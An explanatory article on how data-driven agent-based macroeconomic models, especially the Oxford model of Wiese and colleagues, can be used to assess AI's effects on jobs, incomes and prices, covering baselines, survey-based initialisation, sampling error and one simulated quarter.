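# Using data-driven agent-based macroeconomic models to assess the economic effects of AI

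## What these models are and what an impact assessment asks of them

A data-driven agent-based macroeconomic model is a computer simulation of a national economy that represents individual people, households, firms and banks. These "agents" follow explicit rules about working, spending, producing and lending, and the model adds up their actions to calculate totals such as gross domestic product (GDP). "Data-driven" means the agents start from real records, the model's output follows real economic time series, or both. Economists have used such models to study housing bubbles, pandemics and the move away from fossil fuels, and the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar question.

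That question usually comes from a government department. Ministers want to know how a coming large technological shift will affect growth, jobs, prices and households at different income levels. The UK's energy department asked this about the country's legal cap on emissions for 2038 to 2042. The first six such caps had been set without any quantitative macroeconomic analysis. *Agent-Based Macroeconomics for the UK's Seventh Carbon Budget* (Youngman, Lopes Alves and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent-based model that Oxford researchers adapted to answer the department's question.

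### Measuring a change against a baseline

An impact assessment sets out the likely costs, benefits and risks of a measure before a government department decides on it. The UK government's manual for this work, the *Green Book* (2026), requires officials to compare their options with "business as usual", the outcome they expect if current arrangements continue without the proposal. The economy still changes under business as usual, because firms go on investing and public bodies go on spending their existing budgets. Suppose an industry would add 20,000 jobs on market trends alone and 25,000 with a subsidy. Officials call the first 20,000 deadweight and attribute only the other 5,000 to the subsidy.

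Modellers call the run without the policy or technology the baseline. For any output $Y$, such as employment in quarter $t$, the effect is a difference between two simulated economies:

$$\Delta Y_t = Y_t^{\text{policy}} - Y_t^{\text{baseline}}$$

Most agent-based simulations involve chance, so modellers run them many times with and without the policy and compare the averages. Taking the difference largely cancels out errors that shift both sets of runs by the same amount, such as a slightly wrong population forecast, but it does not reduce errors in the assumptions about how people respond to the policy.

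The choice of baseline can change the result. Evans (2026), in *Q&A*, an explainer for the news site Carbon Brief, reports that the UK government estimated the net benefit of its carbon budget at £865 billion compared with abandoning the net-zero target, and somewhat less compared with continuing current policies. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that when its baseline projections change, its estimates of a policy's effects can also change.

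The difficulty is greater for AI because official baselines already include it. The projections that the CBO published in February 2026 include faster productivity growth as firms adopt generative AI, so adding an AI boom to them would count part of it twice. People also easily confuse two comparisons. Comparing an economy with AI to one without it measures the effect of the technology, although no government could choose the economy without AI. To measure the effect of a retraining scheme, an analyst would compare two economies that both have AI, only one of which has the scheme.

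An impact assessment produces a conditional projection. The World Bank's climate data glossary distinguishes projections from predictions by their dependence on assumptions "that may or may not be realized". *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, says a projection becomes a forecast once somebody brands it "most likely". Anyone can check a forecast of next year's unemployment next year, but they can cleanly test a projection that assumes half of all firms adopt AI by 2030 only if about half of them do. A model's success at forecasting ordinary years is therefore indirect evidence for its projection of an extraordinary year.

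Modellers often write the condition into the simulation as an imposed path, a course of investment, technology or adoption over time that the simulated economy cannot alter. Some imposed paths come from records of what happened. To study the first Covid-19 lockdown, Pichler and co-authors restricted each British industry in their model as the government had in spring 2020. A path for AI adoption over the next decade cannot be based on such a record, and any errors in it carry over into the results.

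### The definition of an agent-based model

Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona (2024), in *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models*, give a technical definition. A model has a large number $N$ of distinct agents, which they index by $i$. Four kinds of quantity describe the simulated economy:

- $\mathbf{x}_{i,t}$, the variables of agent $i$ that change over time, such as a worker's wage, savings and job;
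- $\mathbf{a}_i$, the fixed attributes of agent $i$, such as a year of birth;
- $\mathbf{y}_t$, model-wide variables that change over time, such as the price level or the central bank's interest rate;
- $\boldsymbol{\theta}$, constant parameters that govern the whole system, such as the weight that firms give to past sales when they plan production.

Let $X_t$ stand for the variables of all $N$ agents at time $t$ taken together, and $A$ for all their fixed attributes. The model is then a rule for drawing the present from the past:

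$$(X_t,\ \mathbf{y}_t) \sim \mathbb{P}(X_{t-1}, X_{t-2}, \dots;\ \mathbf{y}_{t-1}, \mathbf{y}_{t-2}, \dots;\ A;\ \boldsymbol{\theta})$$

The symbol $\sim$ means that the left side is a random draw from the probability distribution $\mathbb{P}$, which depends on all earlier values, the fixed attributes and the parameters. Many random processes fit this formula, so Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona suggest two further conditions, that the agents differ from one another and that they interact. Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation meets both conditions. Its agents have a changing position and a fixed race, and they decide whether to move by comparing their neighbourhood with a common tolerance threshold. Brock and Hommes's well-known 1998 model of asset prices does not meet both conditions because it has a continuum of traders of only two to four types, though many economists call it agent-based.

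For example, suppose a simulated accountant loses their job in spring. Their bank balance at the end of summer equals the spring balance plus benefits minus spending, which follows a rule of thumb based on recent income. The calculation does not require supply to equal demand, so goods can go unsold and vacancies unfilled, and both affect what firms do in the following quarter.

The better macroeconomic models add an accounting rule called stock-flow consistency, under which every payment is someone's receipt and every financial asset is someone's liability. When the accountant pays a shop £50, her balance falls by £50, the shop's rises by £50, and the bank still owes its customers the same total. The rule matters when modellers impose a large investment programme. If firms spend £10 billion on data centres, the money has to come from profits, loans or some other identifiable source, and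 the suppliers have to receive all of it. This prevents a scenario from including demand that nobody finances. It doesn't help modellers decide whether the firms would have wanted to borrow.

### How far data enter the model

Almost every economic model has some connection with data, so Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona classify agent-based models along two dimensions. The first is whether only model-wide quantities come from data, or also the variables and attributes of individual agents. The second is whether the output has to match summary statistics, such as the average and volatility of unemployment, or the actual series, date by date.

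Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona call an agent-based model "data-driven" if it uses data to set the starting state of its individual agents, tracks real time series, or does both. Most macroeconomic agent-based models from before 2015, such as the "Keynes meets Schumpeter" family from the Sant'Anna school in Pisa, did neither. They took only model-wide quantities from data and matched only summary statistics. A modeller of that period might have copied a central bank's 2% inflation target but drawn the starting state of firms from a theoretical distribution. A 2019 model by Papadopoulos of inequality and credit tracks real time series but starts its agents without individual data. Otto and co-authors (2017) used data to fill in the agents of a global supply network and study how losses spread, but did not try to follow the historical record. The model of Austria in *Economic forecasting with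 an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) meets both standards.

A department that wants to know which households lose needs a model that meets the first standard, because results for invented households don't show what happens to real ones. Modellers use microdata, which are survey or administrative records on individual people, households or firms, to build a synthetic population whose characteristics match those of the real country. Setting the starting state of every agent is called initialisation. Meeting the second standard gives more reason to trust a model, because matching the actual course of an economy is a harder test than producing recessions of about the right size at no particular date.

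Neither standard covers the behavioural rules. A model can have a perfect synthetic population and still contain a guess about how fast firms cut staff. No dataset directly reports such numbers, called free parameters, so modellers must calibrate them by choosing values that make the model's output resemble historical data.

### The contrast with equilibrium models

Most economists who advise governments on such questions use equilibrium models. They write down what each group wants and what limits it, then solve for the prices and quantities at which everyone's plans are compatible. In the simplest versions, a single representative household stands for the whole population. Central banks commonly use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which track the economy over time as random shocks affect it.

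Economists can often solve equilibrium models with pen and paper, which makes their results easy to explain. These models also treat every decision as optimisation, whereas agent-based modellers have no agreed method and have been criticised for using arbitrary rules. Finally, the people in an equilibrium model work out a new best plan whenever their situation changes, which matters a lot for AI. For example, a worker who expects software to take over an occupation may retrain years ahead. An equilibrium model can generate that response, whereas an agent-based model includes it only if someone wrote a rule for it.

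DSGE models rely on strong simplifications. A model with a single representative household cannot show inequality growing between households. The assumption that people find the best plan is hard to justify for a shock that nobody has lived through before. Economists also usually solve DSGE models with a linear approximation around a steady state, and Hommes and Poledna argue in *Forecasting economic crises* that this step removes the feedback loops through which crises arise. Agent-based modellers simulate the economy forward without that approximation, so they can follow the disorderly transition from one state to another.

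Equilibrium models can also include different kinds of household. An early and simple one is Mark Gertler's 1999 model of workers and retirees. Later ones, called heterogeneous-agent models, track the distribution of households by income and wealth, many with little cash to fall back on, so they too can be used to study inequality. They can show that a tax rebate raises spending more when it goes to people without savings. Because each household has explicit preferences, modellers can also put a value on what it gains or loses. Agent-based models still have the advantage of handling more detail at once. A modeller can give a household an occupation, a mortgage, a landlord and a struggling employer without solving for a set of prices that reconciles everyone's plans.

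### From general patterns to particular countries

Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona trace data-driven macroeconomic models, which are older than the name, to Barbara Bergmann. In 1974 she built a simulated US economy with workers, a bank, a government and firms that stood for whole industries. A real input-output table, which records how much each industry buys from every other, linked the firms. The model fitted US statistics from 1967 to 1970. When agent-based macroeconomics took off some thirty years later, modelers aimed to simulate a plausible economy rather than a specific one, and judged their models by whether they reproduced regularities such as the distribution of firm sizes.

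Poledna and colleagues simulated Austria at full scale, with about one agent for each real one, and made the model consistent with the national accounts of a given year. They took every parameter directly from data or estimated it from time series, leaving none to calibrate. The model's forecasts were competitive with those of standard statistical and DSGE models. The Bank of Canada then extended it into CANVAS, in which each firm forms its own expectations of growth and adjusts its prices to its own costs and demand. The bank's economists used the approach to break down Canada's inflation after the pandemic, which they traced first to input costs, then to expectations, and finally to demand from other firms as the economy reopened.

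The third model in this line is the Oxford model, described in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024). Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues kept the Austrian model's basic structure and stock-flow consistency but rebuilt much of the household and banking side.

| Feature | Austrian model (Poledna and colleagues) | Oxford model (Wiese and colleagues) |
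|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Austria | 38 OECD countries |
| Scale | One agent per real person or firm | One agent per 1,000 |
| Markets | Goods, labour, credit | Goods, labour, credit, housing |
| Household | One person | Several people who share a home |
| Household spending | Fixed fraction of income | Fraction varies, with smoothing and a minimum |
| Household debt | Overdrafts | Overdrafts, consumer loans, mortgages |
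| Banks | One, which cannot fail | Several, which can |
| Calibration | None | Seven influential free parameters |

The household rows matter most for questions about AI. If all households in a model spend the same fraction of their income, moving a pound from a poor family to a rich one doesn't change total spending, so the model leaves out one of the main ways inequality could affect growth. Similarly, a model without mortgages can't show laid-off workers falling behind on their mortgage payments.

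Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti (2025), in *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model*, applied the approach to Italy. *Economic World Model* (2026) replaces hand-written household rules with behaviour learned from US microdata, using Gertler's model as a benchmark. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) forecasts competitively from an input-output table, using a model of Austria with about 2,000 agents, against 8.8 million in the original. It concludes that forecast accuracy comes mostly from the table and owes little to the behavioural rules. The two Austrian models differ in too many ways for this comparison to settle the matter, and both assume that firms combine inputs in fixed proportions. But if the conclusion is right, a good GDP forecast is weak evidence that the simulated households behave like real ones, and an assessment of AI depends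 heavily on modelling that behaviour correctly.

### The steps of an assessment

An assessment with a model of this kind runs in roughly the following order.

1. The modellers build a synthetic population from microdata and set each agent's starting income, wealth, debt and job, so that the totals agree with the national accounts.
2. They fix the rules that agents follow and the order of events within a simulated quarter.
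3. They calibrate the free parameters and test the model on years that the calibration did not use.
4. They choose a baseline and run it many times.
5. They write the imposed path in terms that the model can use: who spends how much on what in each year, and how the technical coefficients change. A technical coefficient is the amount of one input, such as electricity or software, that a sector needs for one unit of output.
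6. They run the model with the path in place and subtract the baseline, which gives the effects on growth, employment and prices.
7. They sort the simulated people by occupation, income and wealth to find out who gained and who lost.
8. They repeat the exercise with other paths, baselines and parameter values, and see which results survive.

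## Building the simulated population from household surveys

Initialisation gives every simulated person a job, an income and a bank balance before the first quarter. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona say that modellers who take these values from data use a mix of principled and unprincipled methods. The main difficulty is making the sources compatible, because household surveys, company databases and national accounts come from different offices and give different totals, which must agree within the simulated economy. How modellers make them agree affects which questions about AI they can use the model to answer.

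### Drawing households and their members

Wiese and colleagues start from the Household Finance and Consumption Survey (HFCS), in which European central banks ask households about their income, property, savings and debts. Each household in the survey has a weight, the number of real households it stands for. They draw households according to these weights until the simulated population is the right size. At one agent per 1,000 people, the UK's population of 69 million becomes about 69,000 simulated people. A survey household that stands for 5,000 real ones typically appears about five times.

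Each draw adds a whole household, so a simulated couple has the wages, savings and mortgage of one real couple. If modellers drew these separately, they would lose the real combinations, and some cleaners would start the simulation with mortgages as large as a surgeon's.

For each person, the Oxford model takes gender, age, education, labour status, industry, earnings and unemployment benefits. For each household, it takes rental and investment income, social transfers, the value of homes and other assets, several kinds of debt, rent, and the share of income spent on consumer goods. Wiese and colleagues then simplify these records in ways that matter later:

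- They add self-employment income to wages, because the model has no self-employed people.
- They count every worker as one unit of labour, whatever their education.
- They pool shares, bonds, mutual funds, managed accounts, voluntary pensions and a few smaller items into "other financial assets". The survey has a separate field for the value of private businesses, which they leave out of this pool.
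- They estimate one rate of return for the whole pool, so a household earns the same percentage on government bonds as on shares in a chip maker.

### Making the survey agree with official totals

The population drawn from household surveys never quite matches official statistics, so Wiese and colleagues first adjust people's labour status until the simulated unemployment and vacancy rates match the official rates. They then compare the number of workers in each of the model's 18 industries with the official count, and where the two differ, they change the industry of randomly chosen people.

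Suppose the draw puts 1,500 agents in information and communication, and the official figure implies 1,600. The modellers move 100 agents from industries that have too many. One of them may be a hotel cleaner, who now works in information and communication but keeps a cleaner's pay and education. The industry total is correct, but the simulated link between industry, pay and education is slightly weaker than the real one. An assessment of AI relies on that link, because AI affects some industries much more than others. Wiese and colleagues do not report how many agents they move.

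Money amounts need a different correction. If $b_h$ is the benefit income of household $h$ in the survey and $B$ is the official total at the scale of the model, the rescaled amount is

$$\tilde{b}_h = b_h \times \frac{B}{\sum_k b_k}$$

where the sum runs over all simulated households. If households report £80 billion of benefits and the government paid out £100 billion, every household's benefits rise by a quarter. This is right if everyone under-reports in the same proportion. It is wrong if some claimants forgot to mention a benefit altogether, since a quarter more than nothing is still nothing, and the missing money goes to people who answered correctly.

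Wiese and colleagues rescale unemployment benefits and other social transfers in this way. They also adjust saving rates until total household spending matches the input-output table, and give all households the same investment rate. They match household wealth to the survey and describe no such correction for it, so if the survey misses a tenth of the nation's financial wealth, the simulated population will lack that tenth too.

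The last entry to fall into place is on the banks' side. For each bank $b$, reserves at the central bank equal deposits plus the bank's own equity minus its loans:

$$R_b = D_b^{\text{firms}} + D_b^{\text{households}} + E_b - L_b$$

This makes the opening balance sheets add up, as stock-flow consistency requires, but any mismatch between the deposits in one source and the loans in another ends up in reserves, where it is hard to notice.

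### Firms and the people who work for them

The firms come from Compustat, a commercial database of the accounts of listed companies. Wiese and colleagues sample from it with replacement until each industry has the right number of firms, then rescale employees, debt and deposits to match official totals. A simulated restaurant therefore starts with the scaled-down finances of a listed company, although real restaurants mostly belong to a family or a few partners and borrow on different terms.

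The modellers do not take a firm's wage bill from its accounts. They divide the industry's total pay $w_s$ by headcount, so a firm with $n_f$ of the industry's $n_s$ workers pays

$$w_f = \frac{n_f}{n_s}\, w_s$$

The model divides each industry's output among its firms in proportion to their number of workers, so every firm in an industry starts with the same output per worker. Firms in the same industry also start with the same average wage. In real industries, some firms are more productive than others, and the more productive firms may well adopt AI first, but the model leaves out these differences at the start of a run.

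The survey doesn't name anyone's employer, so the modellers have to assign one. They choose the assignment that minimises the total gap between what firms pay and what their workers earn:

$$\min \sum_f \Big|\, w_f - \sum_{i \in f} w_i \Big|$$

In an industry with two firms and five workers who earn £20,000, £30,000, £40,000, £50,000 and £60,000, the average wage is £40,000, so the firm with two workers must pay £80,000 in total and the firm with three must pay £120,000. Assigning the lowest and highest earners to the smaller firm matches both totals exactly, but so does assigning it the second lowest and second highest. The data don't show which assignment is right, and both mix high and low earners, whereas in real economies high earners tend to cluster in high-paying firms. If a few such firms replaced their analysts with software, the losses would fall mainly on well-paid people in reality,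 but in the model they would also fall on low-paid workers who happened to be assigned to those firms.

### Household data for the UK

The HFCS covers the euro area and a few neighbouring countries, but not the UK. Wiese and colleagues ran their model for 38 countries, including the UK, but list no other household survey among their sources. They presumably built their simulated British households from other countries' records, adjusted to match British totals. That may be good enough for forecasting GDP, but not for assessing who loses. Youngman and colleagues describe finding suitable UK household data as the main task in building their baseline.

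Three official surveys are the obvious candidates, and each lacks something the model needs.

| Survey | Main strength | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth and Assets Survey | Property, pensions, savings and debts | No full record of spending; excludes Northern Ireland |
| Living Costs and Food Survey | Spending, from two-week diaries | No full record of wealth; small sample |
| Family Resources Survey | Income and benefits | No spending diary; no full record of wealth |

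The surveys interview different households, so joining them requires matching similar people. Youngman and colleagues cite a 2024 precedent in which Milena Büchs and co-authors linked the Wealth and Assets Survey with the Living Costs and Food Survey to estimate the greenhouse gas emissions of individual households.

A link of this kind usually rests on an assumption called conditional independence. Let $X$ stand for the characteristics that both surveys record, such as age, income and housing tenure. The analyst assumes that, among households with the same $X$, savings $S$ and spending $C$ are unrelated:

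$$f(S, C \mid X) = f(S \mid X)\, f(C \mid X)$$

This is often false. Consider two couples of the same age, income and tenure. One is frugal and has £30,000 in the bank, while the other spends everything they earn and has no savings. Linking on $X$ may give the frugal couple's savings to the big spenders. Average savings and average spending stay correct, but the model now has too few households that combine high spending with no savings, which are the households a sudden job loss hurts most.

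PolicyEngine, a free simulator of taxes and benefits, faced a different problem because the Family Resources Survey includes too few rich households. Its developers impute additional wealthy households, meaning they estimate the missing data from the Wealth and Assets Survey, which has better information about wealth. This fills in some of the top of the distribution, but it cannot supply people whom the Wealth and Assets Survey also missed. The UK has about 28 million households, so in a simple random sample of 20,000, each respondent represents about 1,400 households. The thousand richest households would therefore contribute fewer than one respondent on average, even if all of them agreed to take part. Survey designers can improve the odds of including them by sampling more heavily in wealthy areas, although very rich people may still refuse.

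Youngman and colleagues cite both precedents but do not say which combination of surveys they used. *Complexity economics insights for the Seventh Carbon Budget* (Youngman, Barbrook-Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as a prototype that could separate effects by income, wealth, gender and age. The project ended in June 2026. *How can we assess the macroeconomic and inequality impacts of Carbon Budgets?*, an account from the Agile Initiative, the Oxford programme that funded the project, reports that the researchers were still validating their UK household data. It adds that they had done less work on distribution than planned because the government's priorities had shifted towards growth. The simulated British population is therefore unfinished and not yet suitable for ranking winners and losers.

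Austria's statistics office compiled the 2011 census from administrative registers instead of questionnaires. Poledna and colleagues' model of Austria uses census counts of people by activity, along with counts of firms and the national balance sheets. These sources give only group totals, so the model's 8.8 million agents are not based on individual records. Researchers with access to the underlying registers could do much better, because social insurance records connect each employee to an employer, a link that Wiese and colleagues have to construct. The registers would still leave out what people spend, and Austria has had no general wealth tax since the 1990s to make households declare what they own.

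### What a population at one-thousandth scale can resolve

Suppose AI displaces 60,000 workers. At one agent per 1,000 people, they are 60 agents. If the group is spread evenly over the income distribution, each tenth of it contains six of them on average, and the actual number varies from one draw of the population to the next. Its standard deviation, as a share of the average, is

$$\frac{\sqrt{60 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}}{6} \approx 0.39$$

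The sampling error is about 40%. In more than a quarter of draws, a given tenth would contain fewer than four displaced agents or more than eight. An analyst who used only one draw could easily report that twice as many people lost work in the third tenth as in the fourth, when the true numbers were equal.

Averaging over $R$ independent draws of the population reduces the error to $0.39/\sqrt{R}$, so about 60 draws bring it down to 5%, provided the modellers draw new people each time. Wiese and colleagues average 1,000 runs for each forecast, but they attribute the randomness in their output to how buyers, workers and borrowers find their counterparts in the simulated markets. Averaging over that randomness does not reduce the error from an unrepresentative starting population if every run shares it. Using more agents also reduces the error in a single draw, from about 12% at one agent per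 100 people to about 1% at full scale, but full scale takes much more computing.

Neither remedy adds information to the survey. If a country has 30 million workers and the survey interviewed 10,000 of them, each respondent stands for 3,000 workers. The 60,000 displaced workers then correspond to only 20 respondents, or two in each tenth of the income distribution, and the count in each tenth has a sampling error of 67%. A full-scale population drawn from this survey would contain 60,000 displaced agents, but all of them would be copies of those 20 people, so the simulation's results could be very precise and still rest on 20 interviews.

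Redrawing also does not correct systematic errors. If rich households refuse to take part in the survey, they are missing from every draw. The random changes of industry weaken the link between industry and pay in every draw, and every draw uses the same single rate of return on financial assets. The agents are also coarse: one simulated firm stands for 1,000 real firms, so when it goes bankrupt, all of them fail in the same quarter. Averaging many runs doesn't reproduce an economy in which firms fail one at a time and their rivals take over their customers.

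At this scale, results for the whole workforce or a large industry are reasonable after enough draws, but results for a narrow group, such as translators in the lowest fifth of incomes, need a larger survey.

### What an assessment of AI needs from the surveys

The surveys long predate generative AI and were designed for other purposes, so their coverage of the information an AI assessment needs is uneven.

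| Information needed | Oxford model's household data | The three UK surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed occupation | Not used; industry only | Yes, in samples that are thin for small occupations |
| Tasks within the job | No | No |
| Use of AI at work | No | No |
| Share ownership at the top | Pooled with other assets | Best in the Wealth and Assets Survey; few very rich households |
| Savings to cover a spell without work | Yes, but pooled with pensions | Yes, but not alongside full spending |

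Occupation is the most serious omission and the easiest to repair. The HFCS asks people their occupation, but Wiese and colleagues use only the industry of each person's employer, so an accountant at a hospital is in the same category as a nurse. Software that does bookkeeping would affect accountants in all 18 industries but not most of their colleagues. A modeller who knows only people's industries has to spread the accountants' losses over everyone in each industry. Adding occupation would also let the model represent moves between occupations, which a later section covers.

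Data on workers' tasks has to come from elsewhere. Economists usually use databases such as the US government's O*NET, which describes the typical content of each occupation, and assign the same tasks to everyone in an occupation. This gives a rough measure of exposure to AI, but it ignores differences such as those between a solicitor who drafts standard contracts all day and one who spends the week in court. Data on actual AI use is even harder to add. The UK's statistics office asks businesses about it in a separate survey, but an analyst who wants to know whether AI users earn more or have larger mortgages would need to link those answers to households, with the problems that come from assuming conditional independence.

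Share ownership matters because some of the gains from AI will go to the owners of companies. A small number of households own a large part of all shares, so the simulated population has to represent the richest households accurately. At one agent per 1,000 households, the richest 0.01% of British households would be about three agents. Leaving out private businesses makes the top of the distribution even less accurate, because many founders and early investors hold stakes in companies that have not yet listed on a stock exchange.

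The model treats voluntary pensions as spendable savings, a flaw in what otherwise looks like the best-covered item. When a simulated household spends more than its income, it first uses up its "other financial assets", which include voluntary pensions, then its bank deposits, and only then applies for a loan. A 40-year-old in Britain might lose a job with £3,000 in the bank, £40,000 in a private pension and bills that exceed benefits by £1,000 a month. The money would last 43 months in the model but only three in reality, because British savers cannot normally touch a private pension before their mid-fifties. The simulated economy would therefore understate how quickly laid-off workers cut their spending or fall into debt. The HFCS has a separate field for voluntary pensions, so modellers could correct this by keeping them out of the pool.

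## How a shock passes through one simulated quarter

Once every agent has a job, an income and a bank balance, the model moves forward one quarter at a time. In the cycle Farmer (2025) describes in *Quantitative agent-based models*, agents gather information and make decisions, the computer works out the consequences, and these become information for the next round. Agents follow rules of thumb, which modellers take from common sense, expert advice, data on past choices or experiments. Some modellers let agents learn instead, but the Oxford model mostly uses fixed formulas.

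Wiese and colleagues divide each quarter into eight stages.

| Stage | Firms | Workers and households | Banks and public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forecasts | Predict their demand | Receive shared forecasts | Receive the same forecasts |
| 2. Targets | Set production, staffing and pay | Set the lowest wage they will accept | – |
| 3. Labour market | Fire, then hire | Lose, leave or accept jobs | – |
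| 4. Planning | Produce and set prices | Work out income and spending | Government sets benefits; central bank sets its interest rate |
| 5. Housing | – | Look for homes to buy or rent | – |
| 6. Credit | Apply for loans | Apply for loans and mortgages | Banks set rates and lend |
| 7. Goods market | Sell output and buy inputs | Buy goods and services | Government buys goods and services |
| 8. Accounts | Record sales and profits | Update wealth and debts | Banks absorb bad debts; government records its deficit |

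A hypothetical accountancy firm has nine employees who can each produce 10 units per quarter at normal hours. New software raises this to 12.5 units. The firm dismisses one employee, who brought home £6,000 a quarter and whose partner brings home £8,000.

### Forecasts and production targets

At the start of the quarter, the computer forecasts growth and inflation from their own past values, using real data since 2000 and the quarters simulated so far. Firm $f$ in industry $s$ then predicts the demand for its product:

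$$\overline{Q}_f(t) = \big(1+\overline{\gamma}_s(t)\big)\big(1+\phi_F^Q\,\overline{\gamma}_f(t)\big)\,Q_f(t-1)$$

Here $Q_f(t-1)$ is last quarter's demand, $\overline{\gamma}_s(t)$ is the industry's forecast growth, $\overline{\gamma}_f(t)$ is the firm's forecast of its own additional growth, and $\phi_F^Q$ is a weight of 0 or 1. The calibration sets this weight to 0 in all 38 countries, so firms scale last quarter's demand by the industry forecast alone, and a firm with better software does not plan to take customers from its rivals. If the accountancy firm had demand of 100 last quarter and the industry forecast is zero growth, the firm predicts demand of 100 again.

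The firm's production target $\hat{Y}_f(t)$ is the smallest of four amounts:

$$\hat{Y}_f(t)=\min\begin{cases}\overline{Q}_f(t)-\big(S_f(t-1)-\phi^{\text{StY}}\,Y_f(t-1)\big)\\ \overline{Q}_f(t)+\chi^{H}\big(H_f(t)-\overline{Q}_f(t)\big)\\ \overline{Q}_f(t)+\chi^{M}\big(M_f(t)-\overline{Q}_f(t)\big)\\ \overline{Q}_f(t)+\chi^{K}\big(K_f(t)-\overline{Q}_f(t)\big)\end{cases}$$

The first line adjusts predicted demand to account for unsold stock. $Y_f(t-1)$ is last quarter's output, $\phi^{\text{StY}}$ is the share of output the firm wants to hold in stock, and $S_f(t-1)$ is the stock it has. In the other lines, $H_f(t)$, $M_f(t)$ and $K_f(t)$ are the most the firm could produce with its workforce, materials and capital goods, such as machines. The weights $\chi^H$, $\chi^M$ and $\chi^K$ lie between 0 and 1 and determine how strongly each limit constrains the target.

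Before the software arrives, the nine employees can make 90 units. Suppose that the firm has plenty of materials and machines and the right amount of stock. For Austria, the calibrated value of $\chi^H$ is 0.53. The second line then gives

$$100 + 0.53 \times (90-100) = 94.7$$

which is the smallest of the four. The firm aims for 94.7 units and looks for more staff, but it still makes only 90 if it finds none. With a weight of 1 it would aim for 90 and never try to grow, and with a weight of 0 it would aim for 100. If it could hire exactly the labour it wanted, its shortage would shrink from 10 units to 5.3 after one quarter and 2.8 after two.

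With the software, the same nine people can make 112.5 units. The second line rises to 106.6, so the first line, at 100, now sets the target. Eight people can make that, so the firm has one too many. If demand had also risen to 112.5, the firm would have kept all nine.

### Fixed proportions and software

Firms in the model combine inputs in fixed proportions, an assumption that economists call Leontief production. Output equals the smallest of the production target and the amounts that labour, materials and capital allow. The rule for materials is

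$$M_f(t)=\min_{s'}\left(\frac{M_{fs'}(t-1)}{m_{s's}}\right)$$

where $M_{fs'}(t-1)$ is the firm's stock of goods from industry $s'$ and $m_{s's}$ is the technical coefficient for those goods. A bakery with flour for 100 loaves and yeast for 80 can bake 80, and more flour doesn't help.

In the model, a firm that buys twice as much software produces no more and needs no fewer workers. To represent software that replaces labour, a modeller has to raise output per worker from outside the model and, if the software costs money, also raise the firm's input coefficient for the information and communication industry. The model doesn't link these two changes, and the firm won't adopt the software faster if wages rise or software becomes cheaper.

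Other agent-based models let firms choose their mix of inputs. In *Labour reallocation and production-network recomposition in the green transition* (2026), firms divide their spending among inputs to maximise production at current prices. *Structural economic change under the digital transformation* (2026) uses a related model to trace digital productivity gains through 163 industries in 49 countries and regions. However, each country has only four representative households, three supplying labour at different skill levels and one supplying capital. Such a model can show an industry shrinking, but it can't show what happens when an individual family loses one of its two wages.

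### Firing, hiring and pay

Labour productivity enters through the rule for what a workforce can make. Each employee counts as one unit of labour, so for a firm with $n_f$ employees

$$H_f(t)=\phi^{\text{WE}}\,h_f(0)\,n_f(t)$$

where $h_f(0)$ is output per worker at normal hours and $\phi^{\text{WE}}$ is a factor for work effort. No rule changes $h_f(0)$ during a run, so any productivity gain from AI has to come from the modeller.

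The effort factor can hide such a gain. It equals the output that materials and machines allow, divided by what the workforce can make at normal hours, up to a maximum of 1.5. Values above 1 mean overtime, and values below 1 mean part-time work. Suppose the accountancy firm had materials for only 90 units. When the software raised its normal capacity to 112.5, the factor would fall to 0.8, and $H_f$ would stay at 90. The firm would dismiss nobody, but all nine employees would work a fifth less for a fifth less pay. As printed, the wage rule applies the factor to the previous quarter's wage, so pay would fall by another fifth every quarter that the factor stayed at 0.8. A modeller would have to correct this before using the rules for AI. The original example avoids the problem by keeping everyone on normal hours.

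Firms with too many workers dismiss them at random, whatever their pay or tasks. All firms fire before any of them hires, so a dismissed worker can find a new job in the same quarter. Firms with vacancies then take job seekers in random order. Matching does not depend on industry, occupation or education, so a dismissed accountant could start work as a nurse immediately. This probably makes the model understate how long displaced workers stay unemployed.

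Job seekers turn down offers below their reservation wage, which is the higher of the unemployment benefit and their average wage over the past eight quarters. If quarters without work count as zero, as the formula implies, this average falls by an eighth of their old wage each quarter they are unemployed. Each firm offers its own average wage, so well-paid people may wait several quarters for an acceptable offer, while low-paid people take the first one. Workers can also quit with some probability, but Wiese and colleagues' appendix doesn't give the rule or the value.

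The speeds of hiring and firing are set to 1 to simplify calibration, so a firm tries to close the whole gap between its workforce and its target within the quarter. But a firm short of workers sets its target only about halfway between its current workforce and the number it needs (the weight is 0.53), so it tries to close about half of the shortage per quarter, whereas a firm with too many workers removes the whole surplus at once. *Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent Based models* (2013) analyses a much simpler simulated economy, in which an asymmetry between hiring and firing rates can tip the economy abruptly from low to high unemployment. That economy has no government to pay benefits, so the result may not carry over.

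The eight remaining employees' pay changes only with forecast producer-price inflation and work effort. The general rule also lets firms raise pay when they can't fill vacancies, but Wiese and colleagues switch this off. Each of the eight produces 25% more, but their pay doesn't rise as a result. In several other models, including the Austrian one, wages follow productivity.

### Prices, benefits and spending

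Firms then produce their goods and set prices:

$$P_f(t)=\big(1+\overline{\pi}^{\text{PPI}}(t)\big)\big(1+\phi^{\text{DP}}\,\overline{\pi}_f^{\text{DP}}(t)\big)\big(1+\phi^{\text{CP}}\,\overline{\pi}_f^{\text{CP}}(t)\big)P_f(t-1)$$

$P_f(t-1)$ is the firm's previous price and $\overline{\pi}^{\text{PPI}}(t)$ is forecast producer-price inflation. $\overline{\pi}_f^{\text{DP}}(t)$ and $\overline{\pi}_f^{\text{CP}}(t)$ are the pressures on the firm's price from demand and from costs, with weights $\phi^{\text{DP}}$ and $\phi^{\text{CP}}$. The calibration sets both weights to 0 in every country, so the accountancy firm adjusts its price only for forecast inflation, even though its labour costs have fallen. All firms start with a price of 1 and apply the same forecast, so their prices remain equal. AI therefore cannot make legal advice cheaper relative to haircuts in this version of the model,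 which rules out one of the main ways consumers could benefit.

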